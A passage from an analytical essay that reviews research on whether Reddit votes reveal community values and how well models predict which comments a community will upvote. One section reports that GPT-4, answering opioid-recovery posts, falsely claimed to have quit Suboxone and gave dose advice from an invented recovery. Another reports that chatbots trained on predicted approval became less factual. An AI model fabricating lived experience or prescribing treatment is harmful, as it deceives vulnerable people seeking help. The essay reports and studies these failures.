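Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan go further in their study of posts by comparing highly upvoted posts, defined as those in the top quarter for their subreddit that month, with lower-scoring posts from the same subreddit and day. They also control for the hour of posting, the age of the author's account and the author's recent record, including how often the author posted, how often moderators removed the posts and how well the posts scored. This should remove much of the advantage of posting at a busy time or being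 an established author.

But these controls don't include the post's position on the page or its first few votes. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both how a post is written and how well it does, which the researchers acknowledge they can't test. And controlling for an author's past scores can remove too much, because some people have good records from consistently writing what the community values, and the correction counts part of that as reputation.

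Another option is the share of voters who approve, which Reddit's "best" order uses. The number of views then no longer affects the score, except through an allowance for small samples. The late answer has 92% approval and the early one 83%. With the same constants as before, their scores under "best" are 0.83 and 0.78, so the late answer now comes first. The disputed answer has 50% approval, which distinguishes it from one that nobody noticed. Herding and unequal turnout remain problems. Reddit could calculate this share for comments, but outside researchers can't easily do so because Reddit stopped displaying separate totals of upvotes and downvotes in 2014.

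A platform could deal with the effect of position directly by showing comments in random order to a small group of readers and learning only from their votes. Hiding the scores from those readers as well would remove most herding. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings but risked showing people a lot of uninteresting material. Random order also doesn't change who votes. To change that, the platform would have to ask a random sample of members for their opinion, including those who normally only read.

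With all of these corrections, a platform could estimate a, the share of viewers who approve, well enough to correct the ranking of the late answer about ice. The estimate would not distinguish the cycling forum's pun from its brake recall, because voters approved of both about equally.

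## What communities reward and what they say they value

The cycling forum's members gave the pun 700 upvotes, but if asked what makes a good post, they might still talk about safety. Such a mismatch would matter for premise 2, that communities have values of their own. Researchers have looked for these values in what communities upvote and in what members and moderators say. If the premise is true, upvotes and stated values should vary from one community to another, and the two should roughly agree within each community.

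### Naming the qualities of upvoted comments

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, tried to name what communities reward. They took comments from 80 popular subreddits in two periods, May 2016 to February 2017 and all of 2022, and excluded those written by bots or moderators and those that had been removed by moderators or their own writers. For each subreddit and period, they randomly picked 100 comments that scored above the subreddit's 95th percentile, 16,000 in total. They paired each comment with the one it replied to, because a joke or a correction may make no sense by itself.

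GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI, then received each pair with a description of the subreddit. The prompt presented the comment as highly upvoted, with instructions to list one to three keywords for qualities that might explain why, or to answer "N/A" if the comment deserved downvotes. It also included the keywords used for earlier comments, which the model was to reuse where they fitted.

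This produced 249 keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022, many of them near-synonyms. The researchers used another model to turn each keyword into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar keywords into 100 clusters for each year. GPT-4o gave each cluster a one-word name, and the researchers regrouped some clusters by hand. The final lists have 64 entries for 2016 and 72 for 2022, but one entry in each is "N/A", which leaves 63 and 71 values.

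Finally, they sorted the values by how many subreddits showed them.

| Level | Share of the 80 subreddits | Values in 2016 | Values in 2022 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | At least 75% | 3 | 2 | Humour, relatability |
| Meso | 25% to 75% | 13 | 20 | Helpfulness, nostalgia, critical perspective |
| Micro | Less than 25% | 47 | 49 | Expertise, resilience, optimism |

Some of the many micro values may be noise, which would make the list weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks. In 2022 "resilience" appeared in seven subreddits, including forums for college football, films, socialism and credit card rewards, which have little obvious in common. If a single comment is enough to put a value on a subreddit's list, a quality found in one in a thousand highly upvoted comments in every subreddit would appear by chance in about eight of the 80 samples.

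Values that last are more convincing. Goyal and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2022 values of r/2007scape, a forum about an online game, and r/TwoXChromosomes, which centres on women's perspectives. Seven of the game forum's nine values from 2016 were still there in 2022, but all seven were shared with at least 20 other subreddits in 2016. All twelve values from r/TwoXChromosomes lasted, including safety, which few other subreddits showed in either period. This is closer to the evidence required for premise 2, though it comes from only one forum.

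To check the keywords, two annotators read 160 of the comments from 2022. On average, 77% of the values that GPT-4o had listed were present. The annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's α = 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and better without "relatable" (0.73). So a comment labelled as funny was usually funny, but this check can't establish whether people upvoted it for that reason.

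Goyal and colleagues did not extract values from low-scoring comments, so they had no comparison to help distinguish what voters reward from what is common in a subreddit. If a third of all comments in a subreddit are jokes, about a third of its highest-scoring comments will be jokes even when voters don't care about humour.

### Are humour, relatability and concision values?

GPT-4o assigned the value of humour to 51% of the comments from 2016 and 34% of those from 2022. It assigned relatability to 48% and 49%. Concision appeared in every subreddit in 2016 but fell to the meso level in 2022. In the data, these values come closest to being shared by all of Reddit. Goyal and colleagues suggest that moderators could use the macro values as "sensible defaults" for their guidelines.

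Upvotes record both a community's values and its members' tastes. A taste is something people enjoy, whereas members should be willing to defend a value even when they aren't in the mood for it. In 2022 humour appeared in every subreddit except r/legaladvice, including r/depression and r/AskHistorians. Some people on r/depression evidently upvote jokes, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the forum values humour the way it values sympathy, and a worse one to move jokes to the top of its discussions.

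The sampling may also exaggerate the importance of humour. Each comment in the sample replied to another comment, which appears to exclude direct replies to posts. On r/AskHistorians, those direct replies are the answers, so the sample would contain only the discussion beneath them, which probably has more jokes and fewer sources.

Relatability is an odder candidate because it depends on the reader as well as the comment. The annotators disagreed about it more than about any other value, as one would expect if people relate to different things. A forum of commuters will relate to a story about changing a tyre in the rain much more than someone who cycles for the first time at sixty. Voting for relatable comments therefore partly rewards those that reflect most voters' own experiences.

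Communities probably reward concision for its effects rather than for its own sake. A short comment is quick to read, so more of the people who see it may get to the end and vote. The prompt could also have made concision more likely to appear, since it used "concise" as its example of a keyword to reuse. When Goyal and colleagues repeated the extraction with Gemma 3, a Google model, most of the values were the same, and concision was still a macro value in 2022.

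Humour can still be a real value. Members of r/funny presumably think a good post there is a funny one. One way to distinguish a value from mere enjoyment or self-interest is to look for approval that goes against the voter's own enjoyment or interest. On r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue with them, members can give a mark called a delta to a comment that changed their mind. A delta is clearer evidence of a value than an upvote on a joke, because the person giving it is rewarding an argument that proved them wrong.

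### Kindness and upvotes

Goyal and colleagues also report that existing measures of prosocial language miss 82% of the values they extracted. They combined ratings from three models, which score how supportive, agreeable and polite a comment is, and called a comment highly prosocial if its combined rating was more than one standard deviation above the average. They counted a value as missed if fewer than 25% of the comments showing it were highly prosocial. The measures missed 50 of the 64 values in 2016 (78%) and 62 of the 72 in 2022 (86%), which averages to 82%.

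The 82% figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, only about 16% of all comments can be highly prosocial. Relatability appeared in about half of the comments, so even if every highly prosocial comment were also relatable, the measures would identify only about a third of the relatable ones. The figure also gives a value found in a handful of comments as much weight as humour. It does show, unsurprisingly, that communities reward many things besides kindness.

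Another test in the same study is more informative because it compares high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones. The researchers sampled up to 2,500 of each from every subreddit and tested whether more prosocial comments were more likely to be in the high-scoring group. In 2016, they clearly were in r/science, r/aww (a forum for pictures of cute animals) and r/pokemongo. But in most subreddits with a statistically significant result (76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022), more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly.

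GPT-4o's "N/A" answers also support this. It judged that 135 of the 16,000 highly upvoted comments should have been downvoted, most often for offensive language (58 comments) or personal attacks (25). That is less than 1% of the comments, but the true number may be higher because the prompt encouraged the model to find something good in each one.

Moderators emphasise almost the opposite. *The Language of Approval*, the study of highly upvoted posts, cites a survey in which Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan asked 115 Reddit moderators what they wanted to encourage. Of these moderators, 46% mentioned prosocial behaviour, about 36% mentioned quality in general, and 23% mentioned participation and discussion. The two studies measure different things, and a moderator who praises civility may only want people to stop insulting each other. Still, ranking by votes in most of these subreddits would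 slightly disfavour the behaviour that moderators most often say they want.

### Which writing earns a high score

*The Language of Approval* tests features of writing instead of naming values. Goyal and colleagues measured more than 100 language features in 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. These included how easy a post was to read, what share of its sentences were questions and how often it used words that express hesitation. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a post's odds of scoring in the top quarter.

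They call the effects causal, on the untestable assumption that no hidden factor affects both a post's language and its score. They estimate that such a factor would need to be stronger than any they measured to remove the main effects, though it could remove some of the smaller ones. The effects were also fairly stable when they split the five months in two (r = 0.76).

The table converts the main effects into the chance of a high score for a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance. Every row except the last shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

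| Feature | Change in odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompt for discussion, not a narrow request for help | +43% | 32% |
| Easier to read | +40% | 32% |
| More sentences that are questions | −29% | 19% |
| More conjunctions | −8% | 23% |
| More toxic language | −5% | 24% |
| Account less than 90 days old | −6% | 24% |

Several of these features fit what people say they value. Readers reward clear writing and, to a small extent, punish hostility. Reasoning words such as "because" help slightly, and hesitant words such as "perhaps" hurt slightly. The feature with the largest effect is the hardest to interpret. It came from a statistical summary of the posts' meaning. To name it, the researchers read the 30 posts at each extreme and compared their interpretation with one generated by a language model.

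The penalty for questions conflicts more clearly with stated values. "Asking questions" is one of the 21 things that the surveyed moderators wanted to encourage. But most readers have little reason to upvote a question about a problem they don't share, such as a computer that won't start. The question may still be a good contribution, and it may get a perfect answer without a single vote. Ranking by votes would make such questions harder to find, including for the few people who could answer them.

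New accounts had about 6% lower odds of a high score, even after the researchers controlled for the author's record and the post's language. The effect is small, lowering the chance of a high score from 25% to about 24%, but it probably understates how hard a first post is. Every author in the data had already posted at least once in the first two weeks of May, so the data excludes first-time posters. "New" here means new to Reddit, not to the community. Clear writing helped new accounts more, raising their odds of a high score by 65%, compared with 40% for established accounts.

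What a community rewards also depends on which reward one counts. Sad language raised a post's odds of earning gold, a paid reward, by 6%, and its odds of getting a high score by 1%. Posts with many questions were also less likely to get awards. People who pay to reward a post seem to respond to somewhat different things from people who vote on it.

### What the written rules leave out

Goyal and colleagues tested whether communities' written rules mention the qualities that earn votes, as one might expect if those qualities were community values. They read the rules of five subreddits whose scores their models predicted especially well, including r/worldnews, r/DnD and r/unpopularopinion, and labelled each sentence by whether it mentioned any of ten features linked to high scores.

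The rules covered civility, clear titles and formatting. r/worldnews bans misleading titles and words in capitals, and r/DnD requires at least 400 characters of description with an image. The rules contained almost nothing about giving reasons, making comparisons, using numbers or looking ahead, and none of the five gave newcomers advice on writing a post that people would like. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap".

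There is a real gap between what communities reward and what their rules say, but five forums are a small sample, and it isn't obvious that the rules should close the gap. Moderators write rules mainly to give themselves grounds for removing things, such as insults. A rule encouraging people to use numbers would be strange, particularly when numbers raise the odds of a high score by only 2%. Many of the features in the study are small matters of style, such as comparisons on r/DnD, which a community may reward without noticing or thinking of them as values.

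Writing down expectations can be worthwhile when members care about them. The same study describes an experiment on r/science in which a short comment at the top of discussions stated the rules. The comment raised compliance among first-time commenters by about 8 percentage points and brought in about 70% more newcomers.

Communities' rules and what they reward sometimes seem to match, but this may only reflect moderation. Goyal and colleagues found no "guidance" among the values of r/depression and r/Showerthoughts, whose rules prohibit various kinds of advice, and no "personal" value in r/legaladvice or r/science, which restrict personal anecdotes. However, these forums' moderators remove comments that break the rules, and the researchers had excluded removed comments.

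### What members say

Members' stated values are harder to collect than their votes. For *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (2022), Weld, Zhang and Althoff surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits between May and July 2021. Each person named up to three subreddits they belonged to and, for each one, ranked nine values by importance: quality of content, variety of content, diversity of people, trustworthiness, engagement between members, inclusion, size, democracy (members' say in moderators' decisions) and safety from offensive or harassing behaviour. They also rated how their community was doing on each value and said whether that should change.

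On average, people ranked quality first and size and democracy last, but rankings differed considerably between types of community. People in news forums ranked trust 2.62 places higher than people in meme forums did, and people in forums based on an identity, such as r/teenagers, ranked inclusion 1.21 places higher than people in forums for sharing pictures and videos. These rankings support premise 2 better than the list of micro values does, because people were describing what mattered to them and the differences make sense. However, they don't show that two communities of the same type, such as two news forums, hold different values.

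Respondents could rank only the nine values on the list, which didn't include humour. "Quality" is vague enough to cover it, since a member of r/funny who puts quality first may well mean good jokes. GPT-4o, in turn, couldn't extract some values that a survey can ask about, because no one can tell from a comment's text whether its author wants a bigger forum or more say over the moderators. When Goyal and colleagues compared the extracted values with the fuller taxonomy behind the survey, the values covered 11 of its 29 subcategories, or 11 of the 18 in categories that the researchers thought a comment's text could reveal. The extracted values matched 14 of the 21 items on the moderators' list, but missed "supporting newcomers" and "creating a safe environment". Some of the apparent gap between rewarded and stated values therefore arises because the two methods could pick up different values.

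### Disagreement inside communities

Members of the same forum often disagreed, most of all about how safe it was. Weld and colleagues found that members' ratings of their forum's current safety were typically 2.67 points from the community average on an 11-point scale, compared with 1.81 points for the other values. The researchers think this is probably because people who have been harassed on a forum experience it differently from other members, but they didn't ask about past harassment. Members agreed relatively well about whether their forum should focus more on safety.

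Members of a community agreed less about the importance of safety than about the other values. Their rankings of safety were 1.97 places from their community's average, against 1.74 for the other values. If people had ranked the nine values at random, the figure would be about 2.2. So members of a community agree only somewhat more than they would by chance, and some of that agreement must come from opinions that are common across Reddit, such as the high ranking of quality. The study doesn't report how much members of different communities disagree, which is the comparison needed to test premise 2.

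Averages for single communities also need care, because only 404 of the 2,151 subreddits had at least three responses. Safety was the most important value in 171 subreddits and the least important in 176, but many of those 347 results probably came from only one or two people.

Moderators also ranked safety, engagement and diversity higher than other members of the same forum did, and ranked democracy lower, at 7.2 out of 9 on average compared with 5.8 (where 1 is most important). Both groups wanted more democracy, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. On a scale where positive numbers mean wanting more democracy, moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. Weld and colleagues are describing this difference when they write that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic. This matters for learning a community's stated values from its rules, because moderators write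 the rules and have different priorities from other members.

New users viewed their communities more positively than one might expect, given the penalty on their posts. Those who had joined Reddit within the past year rated the quality of their communities' content 0.55 points higher than users with at least five years' experience did, and they also thought the communities were more trustworthy. But the survey covered only people who considered themselves members, so it may have missed new users who left after their first post got no votes.

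### Unwritten norms in health communities

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison of votes with written rules. It examines five higher-stakes forums, all subreddits where people seek help with recovery from opioid use. The researchers first identified the forums' norms so they could find out whether answers written by a language model would respect them.

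They sorted the relevant written rules into six groups. To find unwritten norms, they compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to ten posts in each forum, choosing posts whose replies had very different scores. The method follows *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), which treated scores as signs of a community's implicit norms. Two coders with experience in clinical research on substance use wrote down what might explain the difference in scores in each pair, and a third reviewed their conclusions. This is slower than asking GPT-4o for keywords, but the low-scoring replies provide the contrast that the study of 80 subreddits lacked.

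The highest-scoring replies tended to reassure the person, offer hope, use plain language mixed with the forum's slang, and draw on the writer's own experience. Low-scoring replies were often discouraging, very short or irrelevant, and some repeated the stigma against taking medication for addiction. They sometimes described personal experience too, but mainly to vent, a difference that a keyword such as "relatable" or "personal" would not capture.

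The votes reflected three of the six groups of written rules: don't prescribe treatment, stay on topic and don't stigmatise people. The other three, which protect anonymity and forbid selling and self-promotion, did not appear in the comparison of replies, perhaps because moderators remove most violations before anyone can downvote them. The votes also revealed a good deal that no rule mentioned about how to comfort a frightened stranger. These results are tentative because the comparison covered only 50 pairs of replies and the coders knew which reply had scored higher. They suggest that votes are more informative than rules about what makes a good contribution within the limits of acceptable behaviour that the rules describe.

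Mittal and colleagues then had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer 17,341 posts from these forums, and used another model to check the answers against the norms. About 30% of the answers claimed lived experience, which a language model doesn't have. In one, GPT-4 wrote that it had quit the medication Suboxone and shared the person's frustration. Others gave advice on doses based on an invented recovery. Only about 5% of the answers referred to credible sources. 35% broke the norm against prescribing treatment, which the forums reward people for following and also include in their written rules.

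Newer models may do better, but ranking faces a more general difficulty. Members reward accounts of recovery because they believe them to be true. A classifier trained on their votes could score a fabricated account highly because it uses the same words. Members care whether the writer has lived through the experience, and the text doesn't contain that information.

### When rewards and stated values diverge

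Communities mostly reward the qualities they say they value when readers can see those qualities in a comment and benefit from them immediately. People say they want clear, relevant contributions, and they upvote them. Rewards and stated values diverge when someone other than the voter benefits. A question helps the person asking it, patience helps a newcomer, and a safe forum matters most to the few members who would otherwise be harassed. Rewards and stated values can also diverge when voters can't judge a quality, such as whether a confident claim is true.

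Votes have some advantages as a guide to ranking. They come from far more people than any survey, and they apply to particular comments, whereas a survey answer like "quality" doesn't settle which of two comments to put first. If every member of a gaming forum claims to want strategy advice but upvotes the jokes, it would also be rather high-handed to insist that they don't want jokes.

But stated values are a better basis for deciding what the ranking is for, since an upvote shows only approval. Votes are then most useful for filling in the details, such as what counts as a clear explanation on r/askscience or a comforting reply on a recovery forum. When votes and stated values conflict, which one to follow should depend on why they conflict. The jokes on the gaming forum can stay near the top, because ranking them there harms hardly anyone. Votes are a poor reason to hide requests for help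 or to tolerate harassment, because the people harmed are too few to change the score.

This arrangement needs a way to find out what members as a whole think is good. Rules written by moderators don't show this, and neither does a survey with one or two respondents per forum. It would be better to ask members which specific contributions are good and why, as in the test suggested for premise 3. *The Language of Approval* proposes a similar exercise, in which users and moderators would rank pairs of posts and researchers would compare their choices with a model's predictions.

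## Predicting what a community will approve

Premise 4 is that a model can learn from old votes to predict which new comments members will value. The fullest test of this is VASTU, the benchmark of 75,000 Reddit comments that Goyal and colleagues labelled by score. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with known answers that researchers can use to compare very different models.

### The prediction task

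A model in VASTU can use up to three things: the text of a comment (x), the community where someone posted it (c) and its context (z), such as the comment it replies to. From these it produces a predicted approval:

p = f(x, c, z)

The correct answer, y, is 1 for valued comments (those above their subreddit's 95th percentile) and 0 for the rest (those below its 70th).

Goyal and colleagues left out the comments in between because two comments of similar quality can easily get somewhat different scores. In this benchmark, "valued" means only "highly upvoted".

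The 15 subreddits cover gaming, science, questions and answers, advice and politics, with three subreddits per topic. The dataset includes 2,500 valued comments and 2,500 others from each subreddit, all written between May 2016 and February 2017. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the comments and tested them on the remaining 20%. The data excludes comments of about five words or fewer, including some of the shortest jokes.

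The AUROC is the share of pairs, each matching a valued comment with one that is not valued, in which the model scores the valued comment higher. A tie counts as half. Suppose a model gives three valued comments 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives three others 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first valued comment scores higher than all three of the others, and the second and third each score higher than two. That makes 7 of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

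### How well different models did

These are the main results from the study's later version.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on one community | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression, trained on one community | 0.69 |
| Language models with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one community | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Best large language model given only a prompt | 0.62 |
| Least toxic comment first | 0.45 |

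The bottom row shows the result of using software that detects toxic language and assuming that communities value whatever is least toxic. This did slightly worse than guessing. DialogRPT, an existing model that other researchers had trained to predict scores across Reddit, reached only 0.59 in the study's first version.

Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method than any language model, multiplies each measured feature of a comment by a weight and adds up the results. The features included a numerical summary of the comment's meaning, how easy it was to read, how supportive it was and how often it used various kinds of words. Goyal and colleagues gave most of the same features, along with the text, to ModernBERT, a fairly small language model designed to classify text rather than write it. ModernBERT scored only 0.05 higher than logistic regression, so fairly simple features already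 capture most of what these models can predict.

In the first version, political forums were the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the best models, and science and gaming forums were the least, at 0.69. Goyal and colleagues suggest that valued comments in political forums are consistently civil and well reasoned. Their feature analysis counts against this, because supportive language and words about reasoning both lowered the predictions there. A simpler possibility is that people in political forums vote for opinions they share, and a comment's opinion is easy to detect. For example, one can guess how an attack on socialism will do on r/socialism without assessing its quality.

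The AUROC of 0.74 also depends on how extreme the valued comments are. ModernBERT reached 0.79 when these were the top 1% by score, but 0.70 when they were the top 10%. The benchmark leaves out middling comments, which are common in real forums, and the model would probably do worse still on those.

The models' probability estimates for individual predictions were also weak. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. The trained models in the first version scored between 0.22 and 0.24, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25 on this data.

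### When few comments are valued

Half of the comments in VASTU are valued, but in a real forum only 5% can be above the 95th percentile. This difference matters a lot to anyone who acts on the predictions.

Suppose that 1,000 new comments arrive and 50 of them are valued. A model correctly flags 70% of the valued comments, which is 35, and wrongly flags 35% of the other 950, which is about 333. Fewer than one in ten of the 368 flagged comments are valued. These rates are illustrative, but a model with an AUROC of 0.74 would have them at one possible cut-off if its ratings for valued comments and for other comments followed bell curves of equal width.

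A stricter cut-off on the same ratings might catch 20% of the valued comments and wrongly flag 4% of the rest. The model would then flag 48 comments, of which 10 would be valued, and miss the other 40 valued comments.

Whether this is good enough depends on the use. Moderators looking for contributions to praise would have to read about ten flagged comments to find one, compared with 20 comments chosen at random. Removing every comment the model didn't flag would be unreasonable, because it would delete 15 of the 50 best. Errors do less harm in ranking because it needs no cut-off. In a discussion of 20 comments with one valued comment, a model with an AUROC of 0.74 would rank that comment about sixth on average, compared with tenth or eleventh in a random order.

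### One model for each community or one for all

Goyal and colleagues trained the feature-based models and the text classifiers both locally, on one community's 4,000 training comments, and globally, on all 15 communities' 60,000. In the first version of the study, local training raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.65 to 0.69. XLNet, the best model in that version, improved only from 0.71 to 0.72.

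The contrast between the two methods suggests why local training helps. Logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight. If supportive language helps a comment in an advice forum and hurts it in a gaming forum, a global model's weight will fall in between and be wrong for both. A larger network can avoid this by learning, in effect, several local models at once. For example, a comment that mentions landlords and leases probably comes from r/legaladvice, so the network can learn to treat supportive language differently when such words appear.

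If a global model did as well as local ones, that would cast doubt on premise 2, that communities have values of their own. XLNet's gap of 0.01 is weak support for the premise, particularly as the study seems to compare a single AUROC for all communities pooled with an average of 15 separate ones. But each local model had only a fifteenth of the data, and a global network may be inferring the topic from the text and applying different standards to different forums. Logistic regression can't easily do this, so its larger gap is better evidence that communities differ in what they approve of.

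Knowing the community also helps predict what its moderators will remove. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared models on moderation decisions from 97 subreddits, and the models with information about the particular subreddit consistently did better. Giving ChatGPT the subreddit's official rules helped no more than giving it the subreddit's name. This fits earlier evidence that written rules leave out much of what a community expects.

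The best result for a global model is an AUROC of 0.75, reported in *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on roughly 360,000 comments from about 14,000 communities, without telling it which community each comment came from. This matches the best local model in VASTU, but the task was different. The KARMA model also read the post, the parent comment (the one being answered) and some competing replies. A reply counted as successful if its score was at least 40% of its parent's. If the parent has a score of 1, a reply needs only its author's automatic vote to succeed, so the model could do well partly by recognising parents that few people would see.

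A global model may be the only option for small communities. Scott and Roberts had fewer than 30 comments per community on average, far too few to train a separate model for each. Each subreddit in VASTU supplied 2,500 comments from above its 95th percentile, which requires at least 50,000 comments in total. A forum with 100 comments a day would need more than 16 months to produce that many. Goyal and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that communities share one model and each add a small set of their own weights, but they don't test how little data this would need.

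### What predicts approval in different forums

Goyal and colleagues used SHAP to find out which features mattered in each type of forum. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. They applied it to XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, and averaged each feature's contributions for each type of forum. A positive average means the feature pushed predictions towards "valued".

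Supportive, polite and agreeable language contributed an average of +0.121 in advice forums, the largest of any feature there, but −0.056 in gaming forums and −0.048 in science forums. Words such as "I" and "my" contributed +0.098 in advice forums and −0.070 in science forums. Questions helped slightly in science and question-and-answer forums and hurt in advice and political ones.

These differences make sense given why people visit each forum. Someone who asks r/personalfinance about a debt is often worried, so a kind reply that draws on the writer's own experience is more useful to them. Readers of a gaming forum are more likely to want a joke or a blunt opinion of the latest update. They might welcome a polite reply without upvoting it.

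The contributions are small, though. If they are in log-odds, the usual unit for this kind of model, +0.121 raises a 50% chance to 53%. An average contribution also depends on how a feature affects the model's prediction and how common the feature is. If supportive language raised predicted approval in every community, its average contribution could be positive in advice forums just because people there are more supportive than elsewhere. The differences therefore suggest, but don't establish, that gamers disapprove of supportive language.

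Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, approached the same question with a model that breaks approval down into 19 attributes. Nine are matters of style, such as humour, sarcasm, empathy and verbosity. The other ten are basic human values, such as tradition, security and achievement. Their method has three steps:

1. A large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of one attribute, such as sarcasm, while keeping the message and the other attributes as similar as possible.
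2. For each attribute, a small model learns to tell which of two rewrites has more of it.
3. A further model combines the text of a post and comment with the output of these 19 small models, and learns how much weight to give each attribute in that setting.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict which of two comments had the higher score. It was right 84.9% of the time on average across 45 subreddits, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. Pair accuracy and AUROC share a scale on which guessing scores 50%, but this result doesn't show that the model is better than ModernBERT, because the pairs were different and each community could supply up to 100,000 of them.

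The attributes added little overall. Without them, the same model still reached 83.7% accuracy, so training on each community's votes accounts for nearly all of its lead over GPT-4o. The attributes mattered more in a few communities. On r/humor, for example, adding the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%.

Their main benefit is making the predictions easier to interpret. Supportiveness had more influence on r/raisedbynarcissists, a forum for people with abusive parents, than on any other subreddit. Verbosity had the most influence on r/AskHistorians, and sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following stupid orders to the letter. The supportiveness result agrees with VASTU's finding that supportive language matters most where people ask for help, and it comes from a different method and later data. But when Li and colleagues checked the attributes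 directly, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with approval on r/AskHistorians. Some labels are also hard to take literally. For example, "tradition" was one of the two most important attributes on r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak jokes about oneself.

A model of approval can also learn to give high scores to things that a community wouldn't defend. Scott and Roberts used their model's predictions as a reward for training chatbots, which made them better at handling humour but consistently less factual. This happened even when the chatbots' training included no Reddit comments, so the problem appears to lie in the predicted approval itself.

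### Why prompted models missed valued comments

A prompted model receives no training on the community's votes. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini a comment and a description of the subreddit, and asked for an answer of "HIGH" or "LOW". They also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding three labelled examples from the same community, and listing ten basic human values for the model to consider.

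With the plain prompt, these models rejected over 80% of the valued comments. Asking for reasoning or listing the values lowered that rate by up to about 30 percentage points, but reasoning didn't help the models tell the two groups apart. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.58 with the plain prompt, 0.56 with reasoning and 0.60 with either the examples or the values. GPT-5-mini, which is designed to reason before it answers, scored lowest, at 0.53.

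Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's wrong answers along with the explanations it gave, and found several recurring errors:

- **Wrong community norm.** GPT-4o dismissed in-jokes on gaming forums as irrelevant.
- **"More effort is better".** It treated short or obvious comments as low in quality, even in communities that often upvote them.
- **Missing context.** It called replies unclear when they depended on an earlier comment that it hadn't received.
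- **Wrong standard of evidence.** On forums such as r/AskHistorians, it accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Elsewhere it could be too strict.
- **Humour and sarcasm.** It took jokes literally or discounted them.
- **Profanity.** It penalised casual swearing that the community didn't mind.

Some other mistakes probably had no explanation in the text, because the comment's score depended on when people saw it or what mood they were in.

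The researchers suspect that safety training has taught these models to confuse valued comments with sanitised or effortful ones. That may be right, but the wording of the prompt is also part of the cause. The models had to judge whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes, while half of the comments in the test were. Suppose a comment has qualities that are ten times as common among the top 5% as among the rest. Its chance of being in the top 5% is 34% in an ordinary forum, where "LOW" is the sensible answer, but 91% in VASTU's balanced test. A model that took the prompt literally would reject most valued comments even if it understood the community perfectly.

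The form of the answer also puts these models at a disadvantage. ModernBERT gives each comment a number, but a model that only answers "HIGH" or "LOW" produces a great many ties. For such a model,

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of valued comments labelled HIGH − share of other comments labelled HIGH)

A model that outputs "HIGH" for 20% of valued comments and 4% of the others therefore scores 0.58, as GPT-4o did with the plain prompt. The strict cut-off in the earlier illustration gave the same rates, and the underlying ratings there had an AUROC of 0.74. If the model instead labelled 30% of the valued comments "HIGH" and still scored 0.58, the AUROC of its underlying ratings would be about 0.65. Asking the prompted models for a rating out of 100 might have closed much of the gap with ModernBERT.

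The comparison with the fine-tuned language models is fairer, because they too had to answer with a single label. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.65 after training on each community's comments, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 0.60 at best in the same version. Training on local votes therefore seems to help even when the models answer in the same form.

### Newer models on related tasks

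GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025. Both are far behind the models of December 2026, so their results on VASTU can't show how well a current model would do. Several newer studies use related tasks, but most of the models they test are also at least a generation old.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 examples from 6,919 subreddits, from December 2020 to September 2025. In one task, the model received a profile of a community, a post and about four comments, and had to pick the comment the community preferred. DeepSeek-V3 did best, picking correctly 40% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 39% and Grok-4 at 37%. Guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. If the models' ratings followed bell curves, 40% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, close to the best prompted result in VASTU.

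In another task, GPT-4o had to identify which community a discussion came from, given its comments and the share of approval each one received. It was right 84% of the time, and nearly as often without the approval data. It could evidently recognise a community by the topics its members discussed, but had much more trouble recognising what they liked.

Lin and Wei found that models did better when given raw conversations from the community instead of a summary. The models did worse in communities with fewer subscribers. These communities have the most to gain from a model that needs only a prompt, because they have too little data to train local models.

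Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, found a similar gap between general knowledge of a community and specific predictions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to comment on 2020 news articles about the coronavirus as members of 207 subreddits might have. Naming the subreddit made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at reproducing which communities were more positive or negative overall. But on single articles, the share of its comments that matched the real community's attitude rose only from 59% to 63%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 63% to 62%.

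*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also provides newer evidence of the "more effort is better" error. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and asked models from the DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama families to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When asked to aim for more engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to have more emotion, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers was useless on real ones, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

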